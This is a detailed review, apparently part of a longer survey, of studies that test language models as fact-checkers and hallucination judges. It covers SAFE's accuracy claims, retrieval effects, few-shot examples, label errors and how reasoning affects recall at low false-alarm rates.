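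Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those of crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts. The labels agreed on 72% of the facts, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. The researchers then investigated a random 100 of the disagreements more thoroughly and relabelled them. SAFE matched the new labels in 76 cases, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The paper's claim of "superhuman" performance is based largely on this result.

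If SAFE and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76) and the crowdworkers at most 79%. But nobody relabelled the facts they agreed on, so both figures are upper limits.

The comparison was also uneven because the crowdworkers had used only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia would count against the crowdworkers and in favour of SAFE, so some of SAFE's advantage may come from having more evidence rather than better judgment. According to VentureBeat, the AI researcher Gary Marcus also objected to the word "superhuman" because it might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker". A fairer test would use expert fact-checkers with the same access to the web.

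Disagreements can also be impossible to settle. In *DeepFact* (2026), a different checker disagreed with the labels on 90 of 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had reviewed. At least 14 of the 90 were hedges, general advice or other sentences that arguably can't be true or false. Many of the others were hard to resolve because the experts hadn't explained their labels.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested SAFE against people who could use the whole internet. Three annotators checked 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5%. That is well below 93%, though on a different set of facts. The paper's own checker, BAFE, reached 89.3%. It first looks for each fact on a Wikipedia page, and makes a single Google query only if the page doesn't support the fact.

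Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and that short excerpts from web pages could mislead the judge. SAFE took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, compared with 7 minutes and $0.07 for BAFE. BAFE's advantage in accuracy is less certain than its savings in time and money. It accepts a fact if either source supports it, which suits texts with few errors, and it accepted more than 90% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies. If the 786 facts were similar, a judge that accepted everything would also have agreed with the annotators about nine times in ten.

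Other critics have focused on how SAFE splits the text. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduces a rival checker, had three annotators compare that checker's extracted claims with SAFE's. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues argue that SAFE's relevance check should be dropped too, because it removes facts that matter.

### The cost of having to search

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models worked from memory, with web search or with prepared evidence, and chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory, the standard models reached a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason did little better.

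Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which almost never cited a web page. With prepared summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without web search. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, and the right summary was nearly always in the prompt, so a model only had to find it and copy the rating. Web search had a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would check a claim that nobody has rated.

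Pavlíček and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using one judge, the open-weight Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real claims from the web. The system first searched small collections containing only evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators. Then it searched the full collections, which were all of Wikipedia for the first two datasets and archived web pages for AVeriTeC. The judge could answer that there wasn't enough information, and for AVeriTeC also that the evidence conflicted.

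They also tested whether more searching helps. Take the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names the founder, another gives her birthplace as a town called Alder, and a third places Alder in France. A single search may miss the third, but a model that has read the first two can ask where Alder is. Accuracy is in percent:

| Collection and search | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
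|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one search | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | about 1 |
| Full, one search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | about 1 |
| Full, follow-up searches if needed | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Full, planned list of questions | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | about 4.6 |
| Full, agent that chooses its own searches | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full collections, and no procedure recovered the loss. The samples are too small to rule out gains of a few points, but the agent also showed no clear gain on another 714 Wikipedia claims. A stronger model might make better use of extra searches than this small one did.

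On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss was on claims labelled as having too little evidence. The judge got 49 of those 65 right with the small collections and only 14 with the full one. Missed evidence explains little of the loss, because the judge got 101 of the 128 claims that annotators could confirm or refute right with both the small collections and the full one. The small collections often contained nothing on the subject, so the judge could easily tell that evidence was lacking. The full collection, all of Wikipedia, nearly always contains something related, and the judge treated it as proof one way or the other. Some of those verdicts may be correct, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed.

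On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the judge mostly missed claims that it should have refuted. The search found all the pages the annotators had cited for only 6 of 99 claims. Many of those pages weren't in the archive, so the search couldn't have found them.

Perfect retrieval wouldn't remove all the errors either. With the small collections, the system gave 62 wrong answers on claims that had evidence, and the judge had all the evidence for 56 of them. Sometimes the judge didn't make an inference that the annotators had accepted, such as calculating a percentage from two counts. In other cases, an automatic check overruled a correct verdict. One check, for claims that report what somebody said, was triggered by the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program treated "states" as a verb.

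## ClearFacts and related tests: what examples teach the judge

In the 2023 tests on summaries, solved examples helped some judges and hurt others. In a larger 2025 test, they helped 11 of 12 judges, but the researchers also switched to a stricter instruction when they added the examples, so part of the gain may come from the instruction. In two smaller experiments, a better instruction or a definition of hallucination mattered more than examples. The largest gains came from examples about the same document as the text being judged.

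### Nine examples for twelve judges

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, each with a document that either supports it or doesn't. Eleven of the benchmarks come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that includes summaries and answers with sources. Of the other three, SciFact contains scientific claims, Hover requires the judge to combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and CoverBench includes financial tables and other difficult formats.

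The researchers first removed statements that nobody could check without more context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", and statements that copied the document almost word for word. The first filter alone removed about 42% of the items, so the results apply to fairly clear statements.

They then tested 12 general-purpose models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1, each with and without the same nine examples. The document supports the statement in three examples, lacks some of the information in three, and contradicts the statement in three. Each example includes reasoning that models generated and the researchers checked and edited.

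The table shows seven of the 12 judges. The F1 columns give macro F1 on ClearFacts, the 1,590 items left after the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items. The last two columns give the share of GrayFacts, the 159 ambiguous items, that each judge accepted as supported. These shares are calculated from the study's breakdown by type of ambiguity.

| Judge | F1, no examples | F1, nine examples | Ambiguous items accepted, no examples | Ambiguous items accepted, nine examples |
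|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 86% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 87% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 | about 84.4 | 56% | 39% |

One of the study's tables gives Qwen2.5 32B a score of 81.2 both with and without examples. The score with examples looks like a mistake, because another table gives 83.9, which is also the average of Qwen's scores on the four groups of benchmarks, weighted by size. Claude's score with examples is also calculated as a weighted average.

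With this many items, a score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Most of the gains are therefore too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain Claude's loss.

### The instruction changed too

The zero-shot prompt came from the search-based checker SAFE and instructed the judge to accept a statement that the document strongly implies, even if the document doesn't state it. The prompt with examples instructed the judge to use only the document and to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from it.

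The difference matters for items such as one about the betting company Paddy Power. According to the document, the company deleted an offensive tweet and a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The statement to be checked is that Paddy Power apologized. With the zero-shot prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini accepted the statement on the grounds that the company had "effectively apologized." The stricter instruction gives a judge good reason to reject it.

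Both prompts included the same three labels and an instruction to reason before the verdict, so neither feature alone explains the gain. But only the prompt with examples showed what the reasoning should look like, with separate marks for information extracted from the document and for inferences. The gain could come from the stricter instruction, the reasoning in the examples, their verdicts or a mixture. A run with the stricter instruction and no examples would have narrowed this down, but Seo and colleagues didn't report one.

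The GrayFacts columns suggest that much of the change came from stricter judging. All seven judges accepted fewer ambiguous statements with the second prompt. Claude was already by far the strictest, and it was the only one of the 12 whose F1 fell. A prompt that mainly makes judges stricter would have this effect, because it would help lenient judges and make an already strict one too strict. The study doesn't report misses and false alarms separately for the prompted judges, so we can't confirm this on the clear items.

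The examples themselves may also have made the judges stricter. Six of the nine end in a rejection, but only 44% of the ClearFacts statements are unsupported. A judge that copied the rejection rate of its examples would reject too many statements.

### Do examples convey edge cases?

Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because fact-checking has many edge cases, which are hard to cover in an instruction. If so, the choice of examples should matter a lot, because nine examples can cover only a few cases.

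The choice of examples mattered very little. The researchers made four more sets of nine examples in the same way and tried them on four judges. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with the new sets, Gemini between 85.3 and 85.9, Qwen between 83.5 and 84.7, and Llama 3.1 8B between 73.4 and 75.1. All 16 scores are well above the same judge's zero-shot score. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method of making examples is reliable, which is fair. But the instruction was presumably the same with every set, so the scores would also look like this if the instruction accounted for most of the improvement.

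The examples also had no direct connection with the benchmarks. They came from ANLI, a dataset of inference problems that people wrote to fool models, and from synthetic statements that the researchers produced. Such examples can teach a judge to check every part of a statement and to combine facts from several passages, but not how the annotators of a particular benchmark treated rounded numbers or nicknames.

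The results by benchmark fit that second possibility better. All 12 judges improved on Hover, which requires combining facts, as the synthetic examples did. GPT-4o gained most there, rising from 78.2 to 85.4. On CoverBench, seven judges improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. o1 fell from 81.9 to 78.5 and o3-mini from 84.1 to 80.6, although with 238 items either drop could be due to chance. Seo and colleagues point out that a few examples can't cover all of CoverBench's formats.

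### Wrong and debatable labels

To find bad labels without rereading all 1,749 items, Seo and colleagues had four models judge every item: o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. In 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o-mini then checked the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and sound inference. The researchers kept an item only if the reasoning passed all three checks.

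This left 344 items. Two of the researchers reviewed each one, spending about four minutes per item, and initially agreed on only 52.4%. After a second round, they decided that 117 items had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and 68 were mistakes by the models. About 16% of the collection therefore had a wrong or debatable label. Labels were least reliable for the older news summaries. The original labels marked 47 of 94 summaries of CNN articles as unsupported, while ClearFacts marks only 21.

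The researchers sorted the ambiguous items by the main source of doubt:

- Context (38%): the document is incomplete or indirect, for example when it gives only a person's surname and the statement gives the full name.
- Language (30%): a phrase has more than one reasonable reading, as with Paddy Power's apology.
- Knowledge (20%): the verdict depends on a fact outside the document. One document lists a phonetic symbol among the consonants of the Araona language, and the statement says that the language has the Spanish "ñ", which is the same sound.
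- Numbers (10%): the verdict depends on how much rounding to allow.

The remaining items fit none of these types.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the zero-shot judges. Before the correction, MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against documents, ranked second of nine with 73.4, ahead of o1 with 72.7. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck ranked fifth with 81.2, and o1 ranked second with 85.4.

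Part of this change comes from the method. The researchers looked for errors only where a general-purpose model had disagreed with the label, and every correction changed the label to that model's verdict. A wrong label stayed in the data if all four models agreed with it. The reviewers also saw the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 is closely related to two of them and probably benefits too.

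Selection also explains why o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on GrayFacts while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's verdict had contradicted its label, so any judge that resembles those models will score badly. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose verdicts differed more from the rest, scored 30.9 and 26.7. Seo and colleagues suspect instead that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. The verdicts of o1 and Claude matched on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, which is better evidence of real ambiguity than the low scores.

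The corrections don't explain the gain from the second prompt. The four models had used the zero-shot prompt, so any bias should favour that prompt. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact benchmarks, o1 gained 7.3 points with the original labels and 5.5 with the corrected ones.

### Examples in the prompt or in training

MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 35,000 items, so it is much cheaper to run than the large judges. How it compares with them depends on their prompt. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored below MiniCheck on ClearFacts, and Qwen2.5 32B tied with it. With the nine-example prompt, only Llama 3.1 8B still scored lower. Seo and colleagues recommend comparing any specialized checker with large models that are given examples in the prompt, which several earlier studies had not done.

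MiniCheck was weakest when it had to combine facts or read complex formats. It scored 76.8 on Hover and 60.0 on CoverBench, compared with 87.9 and 78.5 for o1 with examples. Seo and colleagues therefore trained their own checker, ClearCheck, on harder material. A model took a fact from a Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it and answered the question from another page, repeating these steps until it could write a statement that depended on several pages. To make unsupported versions, the researchers removed one of the pages or changed a detail.

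ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 57,000 ANLI items and 25,200 synthetic ones, so the two models can be compared directly. The original model scored 67.2 with the zero-shot prompt and 73.9 with nine examples, while ClearCheck scored 83.8. For a model this small, training helped much more than adding a few examples to the prompt.

### Annotated errors from the same article

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a method that uses examples differently. Its data came from FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated words in each summary and the relevant part of the article. To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine summaries of the same article in the prompt, along with the annotators' marks.

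The table gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench, with the best of three zero-shot prompts for each judge:

| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | Nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Every judge except Llama 3.1 8B gained between 9 and 15 points, far more than Seo and colleagues' judges did. FaithBench left a lot of room for improvement because its creators had picked articles on which existing detectors disagreed. On RAGTruth, a less extreme dataset, the annotated responses raised o3-mini's macro F1 from 76.9 to 83.4 for question answering and from 73.6 to 80.2 for summaries.

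Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries. With more of them, o3-mini caught clearly more hallucinations and wrongly flagged only slightly more sound summaries. This is stronger evidence that examples help than the ClearFacts comparison is, because this test varied the examples themselves.

Unlike examples about unrelated documents, these examples show the judge where models go wrong in this particular article and which of its sentences are relevant. If two models made the same mistake, the judge can recognize it from the example. The annotations therefore serve partly as evidence, which may be why they help so much more.

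Examples were less useful for teaching a labelling rule. FaithBench's annotators had a separate label, "benign", for details that are true but missing from the article. Tamber and colleagues asked o3-mini to use this label too, and gave it nine annotated summaries of the same article each time. It applied the label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and called 51 of them sound. The annotators often disagreed about this label, so the examples may have been inconsistent, but the result suggests that examples don't reliably convey edge cases.

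FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it can't check a summary of a new document. It suits leaderboards, where many models summarize the same articles. Across the ten models in FaithBench, its ranking put 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses the HHEM classifier.

### Two ablations from 2024

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. Its 2024 hallucination task, SHROOM, drew 42 teams and used 4,000 outputs from systems that translate text, paraphrase it or define words, as *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) reports. Five annotators voted on each output. Two teams tested what the parts of their prompts contributed.

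Allen, Polat and Groth (2024), in *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, wrote a prompt with four parts besides the item: a description of the task, a role such as "lexicographer", a definition of hallucination, and one example for each label. They removed the parts one after another and tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 499 items. Accuracy rose when they removed the examples. The task description and the role made little difference, but removing the definition clearly lowered accuracy.

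The examples were probably too easy. GPT-4 had labelled them zero-shot, and nobody had corrected its verdicts. The selection method favoured items on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time, because those verdicts were most likely to be right. Such examples can't show a judge how to decide a close case, and some may still have been mislabelled. The result is therefore a warning about automatically generated examples rather than about examples in general.

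With GPT-4 as the judge, the team's system matched the majority vote on 92.9% of the items where the annotators were unanimous, but only 62.1% of those where they split three to two. Nearly three in five of its errors were on the split items, where one changed vote would have reversed the label.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, used examples with human labels, which they picked at random from the organizers' trial data. Their judge was an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They compared the organizers' short instruction with their own, which described the task and included more of the available information. These are accuracies on the competition's two tracks, each with about 500 items:

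| Examples | Organizers' instruction | Improved instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 / 76.4 | not run |
| 2 | 74.5 / 77.4 | 77.0 / 80.6 |
| 4 | 76.2 / 77.2 | 78.2 / 80.6 |
| 6 | 76.4 / 77.4 | 77.2 / 80.4 |
| 8 | 76.2 / 77.2 | 77.4 / 80.4 |

Examples raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points, which could be chance with so few items. The improved instruction added 0.8 to 2.5 points on the first track, and about 3 points on the second regardless of the number of examples. Wei and colleagues didn't test the improved instruction without examples, so we can't tell from the table whether a judge with good instructions needs them.

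With these prompts, going from four examples to six or eight changed accuracy by at most one point. The number of examples mattered more when the team added chain-of-thought to the improved instruction and reasons to the examples. Accuracy on the first track then rose from 76.6% with four examples to 77.4% with six and 79.2% with eight, the team's best result for a prompt on that track. On the second track it rose only from 79.6% to 80.4%, so the larger gain on the first may be partly chance. Allen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo became more accurate with two examples per label instead of one, and hardly changed after that. But with more examples, the judge's estimated probabilities, which came from asking it the same question several times, matched the annotators' split votes less well.

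Both teams gave the judge equal numbers of sound and hallucinated examples. Neither team tried other proportions or tested the order of the examples, and Seo and colleagues and Tamber and colleagues didn't either. The balance could well matter. In FaithBench, only 203 of the 750 summaries have no annotated problems, so the typical FaithJudge prompt contains mostly flawed summaries. That may be one reason the judge flagged more as the number of examples grew.

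### Marking the hallucinated words

The 2025 edition of the task, Mu-SHROOM, offers no comparable test of examples. Teams had to mark the exact hallucinated words in answers to questions in 14 languages. The main score is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. The 2026 edition covers models that process images as well as text (Vazquez, Sinha and Li, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026).

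In Mu-SHROOM, a judge needs to find errors and also learn the convention for how much text to mark. If an athlete won gold and the answer says "a silver medal", an annotator might mark one word or all three. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled the English development set themselves, and their overlap with the official labels averaged only 0.43. Their best system followed the official convention more closely, with an overlap of 0.57 on the same set.

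That system automatically searched many combinations of instruction and examples and kept those that scored best on labelled data. On the English test set, this raised GPT-4o's overlap from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.61, depending on which measure the search was set to maximize. The score rose in nine of the 14 languages, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Because the search changed the instruction and the examples together, the gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

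Two other teams used examples but didn't test a prompt without them. Both ran into an edge case of the kind Seo and colleagues had in mind. Misspellings were rarely labelled as hallucinations in the official data, but language models often flagged them. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, told Llama 3.1 8B to ignore typos and grammatical mistakes, and its overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.29. They suspect the model couldn't tell typos from hallucinations, since both are errors, and so ignored some of each. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried a rule that counted misspellings as hallucinations, but dropped it because it didn't match the labels.

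The failed typo rule shows that an instruction about an edge case can backfire, at least with a small model, which supports half of Seo and colleagues' explanation. Nobody tested the other half by giving the same model an example with a harmless typo. Retrieved evidence had a clearer effect. When Kobus and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to a Gemini 1.5 Pro prompt that already had two examples, the model's average overlap in four languages rose from 0.41 to 0.54.

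## Reasoning before the verdict: accuracy against false alarms

In the 2023 experiments, which counted yes-or-no verdicts, asking for reasoning helped GPT-4 on FELM but hurt it on FactCC. A judge can also score how likely an answer is to be hallucinated, so users can decide how many false alarms to accept. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning made judges more accurate overall, but judges allowed to flag only 1% of sound answers caught fewer hallucinations with reasoning than without it. That drop depends heavily on HaluEval, which supplied most of the test items.

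### From a verdict to a threshold

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a passage and an answer. Each judge had to reply "PASS" if the passage supported the answer and "FAIL" if it didn't.

With reasoning off, the researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to where the verdict belongs, and read the probabilities the model assigned to "PASS" and "FAIL" as the next token. With reasoning on, the model first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then read the same two probabilities. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, is the probability of "FAIL" divided by the sum of the two. Because the verdict comes first when reasoning is off, the model can't precede it with the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues found in many "direct" replies.

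By default, the judge flags an answer if its score is above 0.5. To limit false alarms to 1%, the researchers raise the threshold until only 1% of the sound answers score above it. They then count how many hallucinated answers still score above it.

Here is an invented example with 100 sound and 100 hallucinated answers, scored by the same judge with reasoning off and on:

| Score | Off: sound | Off: hallucinated | On: sound | On: hallucinated |
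|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 60 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1 | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 24 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 90 | 15 |

At the default threshold, turning reasoning on increases the number of hallucinations the judge catches from 75 to 85 and reduces false alarms from 25 to 10. Accuracy rises from 75% to 87.5%.

If only one false alarm is allowed, the judge catches 45 hallucinations with reasoning off, at a threshold of 0.9. With reasoning on, eight sound answers score above 0.99, so the threshold has to rise to 0.999. That removes seven of the false alarms but also misses 60 hallucinations with similar scores, leaving 20 caught. If ten false alarms are acceptable, reasoning is better again, with 85 hallucinations caught compared with at most 75 without it.

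Reasoning lowers recall at 1% because a few sound answers end up among the most confidently flagged hallucinations. Pushing every score towards 0 or 1 would not change recall at 1% if the scores stayed in the same order.

### Ten judges with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues used HaluBench, which combines HaluEval's question-answering data with five smaller datasets. PubMedQA and CovidQA contain medical questions, FinanceBench contains financial ones, DROP has questions that require steps such as counting or arithmetic, and RAGTruth contains model responses with human labels.

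The researchers tested eight judges zero-shot. Five were standard Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which reasoned only when the prompt told them to. The other three were trained to reason, and the researchers turned this off by inserting an empty reasoning block. They also tested two Llama 3 models, Lynx 8B and 70B, that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect hallucinations with reasoning.

The table gives percentages with reasoning off and then on. It leaves out the smallest judge, Llama 3 1B, which did little better than guessing in either mode.

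| Judge | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% | Recall at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.2 / 73.1 | 29.0 / 20.9 | 44.1 / 43.9 | 58.6 / 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.7 / 79.1 | 46.1 / 28.2 | 59.4 / 53.7 | 71.4 / 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.8 / 80.3 | 46.1 / 38.0 | 59.4 / 61.9 | 71.6 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.7 / 83.8 | 51.0 / 32.6 | 64.1 / 65.4 | 76.9 / 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 | 65.6 / 69.1 | 77.4 / 84.8 |
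| K2-Think | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 | 69.6 / 68.2 | 81.5 / 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.4 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 35.0 | 65.9 / 66.0 | 77.9 / 84.2 |
| Lynx 8B | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 | 59.0 / 60.5 | 71.6 / 77.9 |
| Lynx 70B | 76.4 / 86.5 | 56.0 / 52.7 | 69.1 / 68.5 | 81.9 / 81.1 |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of all nine judges and lowered their recall at 1%. At 3%, seven of the nine still had higher recall with reasoning off. At 5% they were about evenly split, and at 15% all but Lynx 70B did better with reasoning on.

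Fine-tuning didn't remove the trade-off. Lynx 8B had higher recall at 1% than the original Llama 3 8B, by 17.5 points with reasoning off and 14.5 with it on. The Lynx 70B row may be unreliable because its recall figures for FinanceBench are identical to those of Lynx 8B, probably because of a copying mistake.

At the default threshold with reasoning on, QwQ-32B had a recall of 82.2% and a false-positive rate of 10.3%. If 20 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, it would catch about 16 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, it would raise about ten false alarms in either mode and catch ten hallucinations with reasoning off or eight with it on.

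The researchers also traced how confidence develops by interrupting Llama 3 8B after each token of its reasoning and reading the score at that point. For sound answers that the model ended up flagging, the average score rose steadily to near certainty. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected answers with wrong final verdicts. But a final score of 0.6 would have been enough to flag an answer, and the scores usually ended far higher.

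### The weight of HaluEval

The averages above weight each dataset by its size, so HaluEval counts for about two thirds of them. The results for QwQ-32B differ greatly between datasets (again with reasoning off, then on):

| Dataset | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 84.8 / 86.1 | 66.2 / 45.9 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 / 83.7 | 54.0 / 23.6 |
| RAGTruth | 83.6 / 77.8 | 14.4 / 10.6 |
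| DROP | 54.7 / 80.4 | 7.0 / 6.4 |
| FinanceBench | 60.2 / 89.5 | 10.2 / 15.8 |
| CovidQA | 85.1 / 94.8 | 26.6 / 70.6 |

Chegini and colleagues' tables contain clear exceptions to the trade-off, which they say holds across all models and datasets. On CovidQA, reasoning raised recall at 1% for five of the ten judges, including all three that were trained to reason. Averaged over the datasets other than HaluEval, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% is 25.7% with reasoning and 22.6% without it. Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1 also do better with reasoning on this average, while the other seven judges still do better without it.

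The smaller datasets give rough estimates. CovidQA has about 500 sound answers, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows about five, and a few unusual answers can shift the threshold a lot. HaluEval gives steadier figures, but its false answers are much longer than its correct ones. A judge that answers at once may be more influenced by length than one that works through the passage, which would give it an advantage on this dataset, though nobody has tested this.

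The accuracy gain also varied by dataset. It was largest on DROP and FinanceBench, where checking an answer often takes a calculation. On PubMedQA, reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by six points. The judge caught 95.0% of the hallucinations there but wrongly flagged 27.6% of the sound answers.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so users can instead prompt the judge for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. A "hallucinated" verdict with 90% confidence then becomes a score of 0.90, and a "sound" verdict with 90% confidence becomes 0.10.

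Chegini and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for hallucination detection, but their published comparison covers only a related task, deciding whether a text is safe. With reasoning off, QwQ-32B's average recall across nine safety datasets, at a 1% false alarm rate, was 30.6% with token scores and 10.0% with stated confidence. With reasoning on, average recall was 16.8% with token scores and 15.5% with stated confidence. Recall with stated confidence was zero on five datasets with reasoning off and on four with reasoning on.

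The researchers attribute these failures to the coarseness of the stated scores. If a judge gives the same score of 95% to 40 of 1,000 sound texts, no threshold can flag only ten of them. To keep false alarms within 1%, the user has to set the threshold above 95% and miss every faulty text that also scored 95%. The same problem should affect hallucination detection, although how much is missed may differ.

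### Averaging the two modes

The simplest remedy the researchers tried was to run the judge with reasoning on and with it off, then average the two scores. On CovidQA, this gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 70.6% with reasoning on and 26.6% with it off. They report that across the hallucination datasets, averaging matched or beat the better mode in accuracy and in recall at that false-alarm rate.

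Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning helps when the two modes make different mistakes. Suppose a sound answer scores 0.995 with reasoning and 0.30 without it, while a hallucinated one scores 0.995 and 0.92. Reasoning alone can't separate them, but their averages are about 0.65 and 0.96. A sound answer that scores high in both modes will still be a false alarm. If the judge already uses reasoning, adding the direct score takes little extra computation because it requires only one more pass over the prompt.

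### Confidence and reasoning effort in newer models

Reasoning also makes newer models more overconfident. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 87 kinds of decision, such as recognizing phishing or grading another model's answer. It too measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer token. Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence in its choices rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 points to 22. Most of these decisions don't involve hallucinations, and the study didn't measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

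A little reasoning can be worse than none. DiffusionGemma, one of the four models tested this way, fell from 69.7% without reasoning to 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens. This is another reason to suspect that FELM's 100-token cap lowered its judges' scores.

Two studies of judges that choose the better of two responses suggest that small models benefit most from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points and took less than twice the computation. Adding solved examples raised accuracy modestly and took more than eight times the computation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that larger models have less room to improve because they already judge well without reasoning. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), thinking made Qwen3 models catch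 more hallucinations and answer "uncertain" less often.

### HalluClean: plan, reason, then judge

*HalluClean* is a set of zero-shot prompts that split the judge's work into steps. The judge first reads a short description of the kind of text it has to check. It then writes a plan and carries it out step by step. Another prompt gives the judge its own analysis and asks for a "Yes" or "No". If the verdict is "Yes", a further prompt asks it to correct the text.

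An ablation with GPT-3.5-turbo added the parts one at a time. The test used 400 items from each of HaluEval's three synthetic tasks, 400 mathematics problems (some unanswerable) and 300 pairs of statements (some contradictory). Half the items in each set were faulty. The table gives accuracy, with recall and the false-positive rate in brackets. The bracketed figures can be derived from the published accuracy and F1 because the sets are balanced.

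| Task | Direct question | With task description | With planning and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 59.3 (21 / 2) | 59.0 (27 / 9) | 66.5 (71 / 38) |
| Dialogue | 66.0 (58 / 26) | 67.8 (75 / 39) | 69.3 (89 / 51) |
| Summarization | 55.8 (15 / 3) | 65.3 (52 / 22) | 69.2 (60 / 21) |
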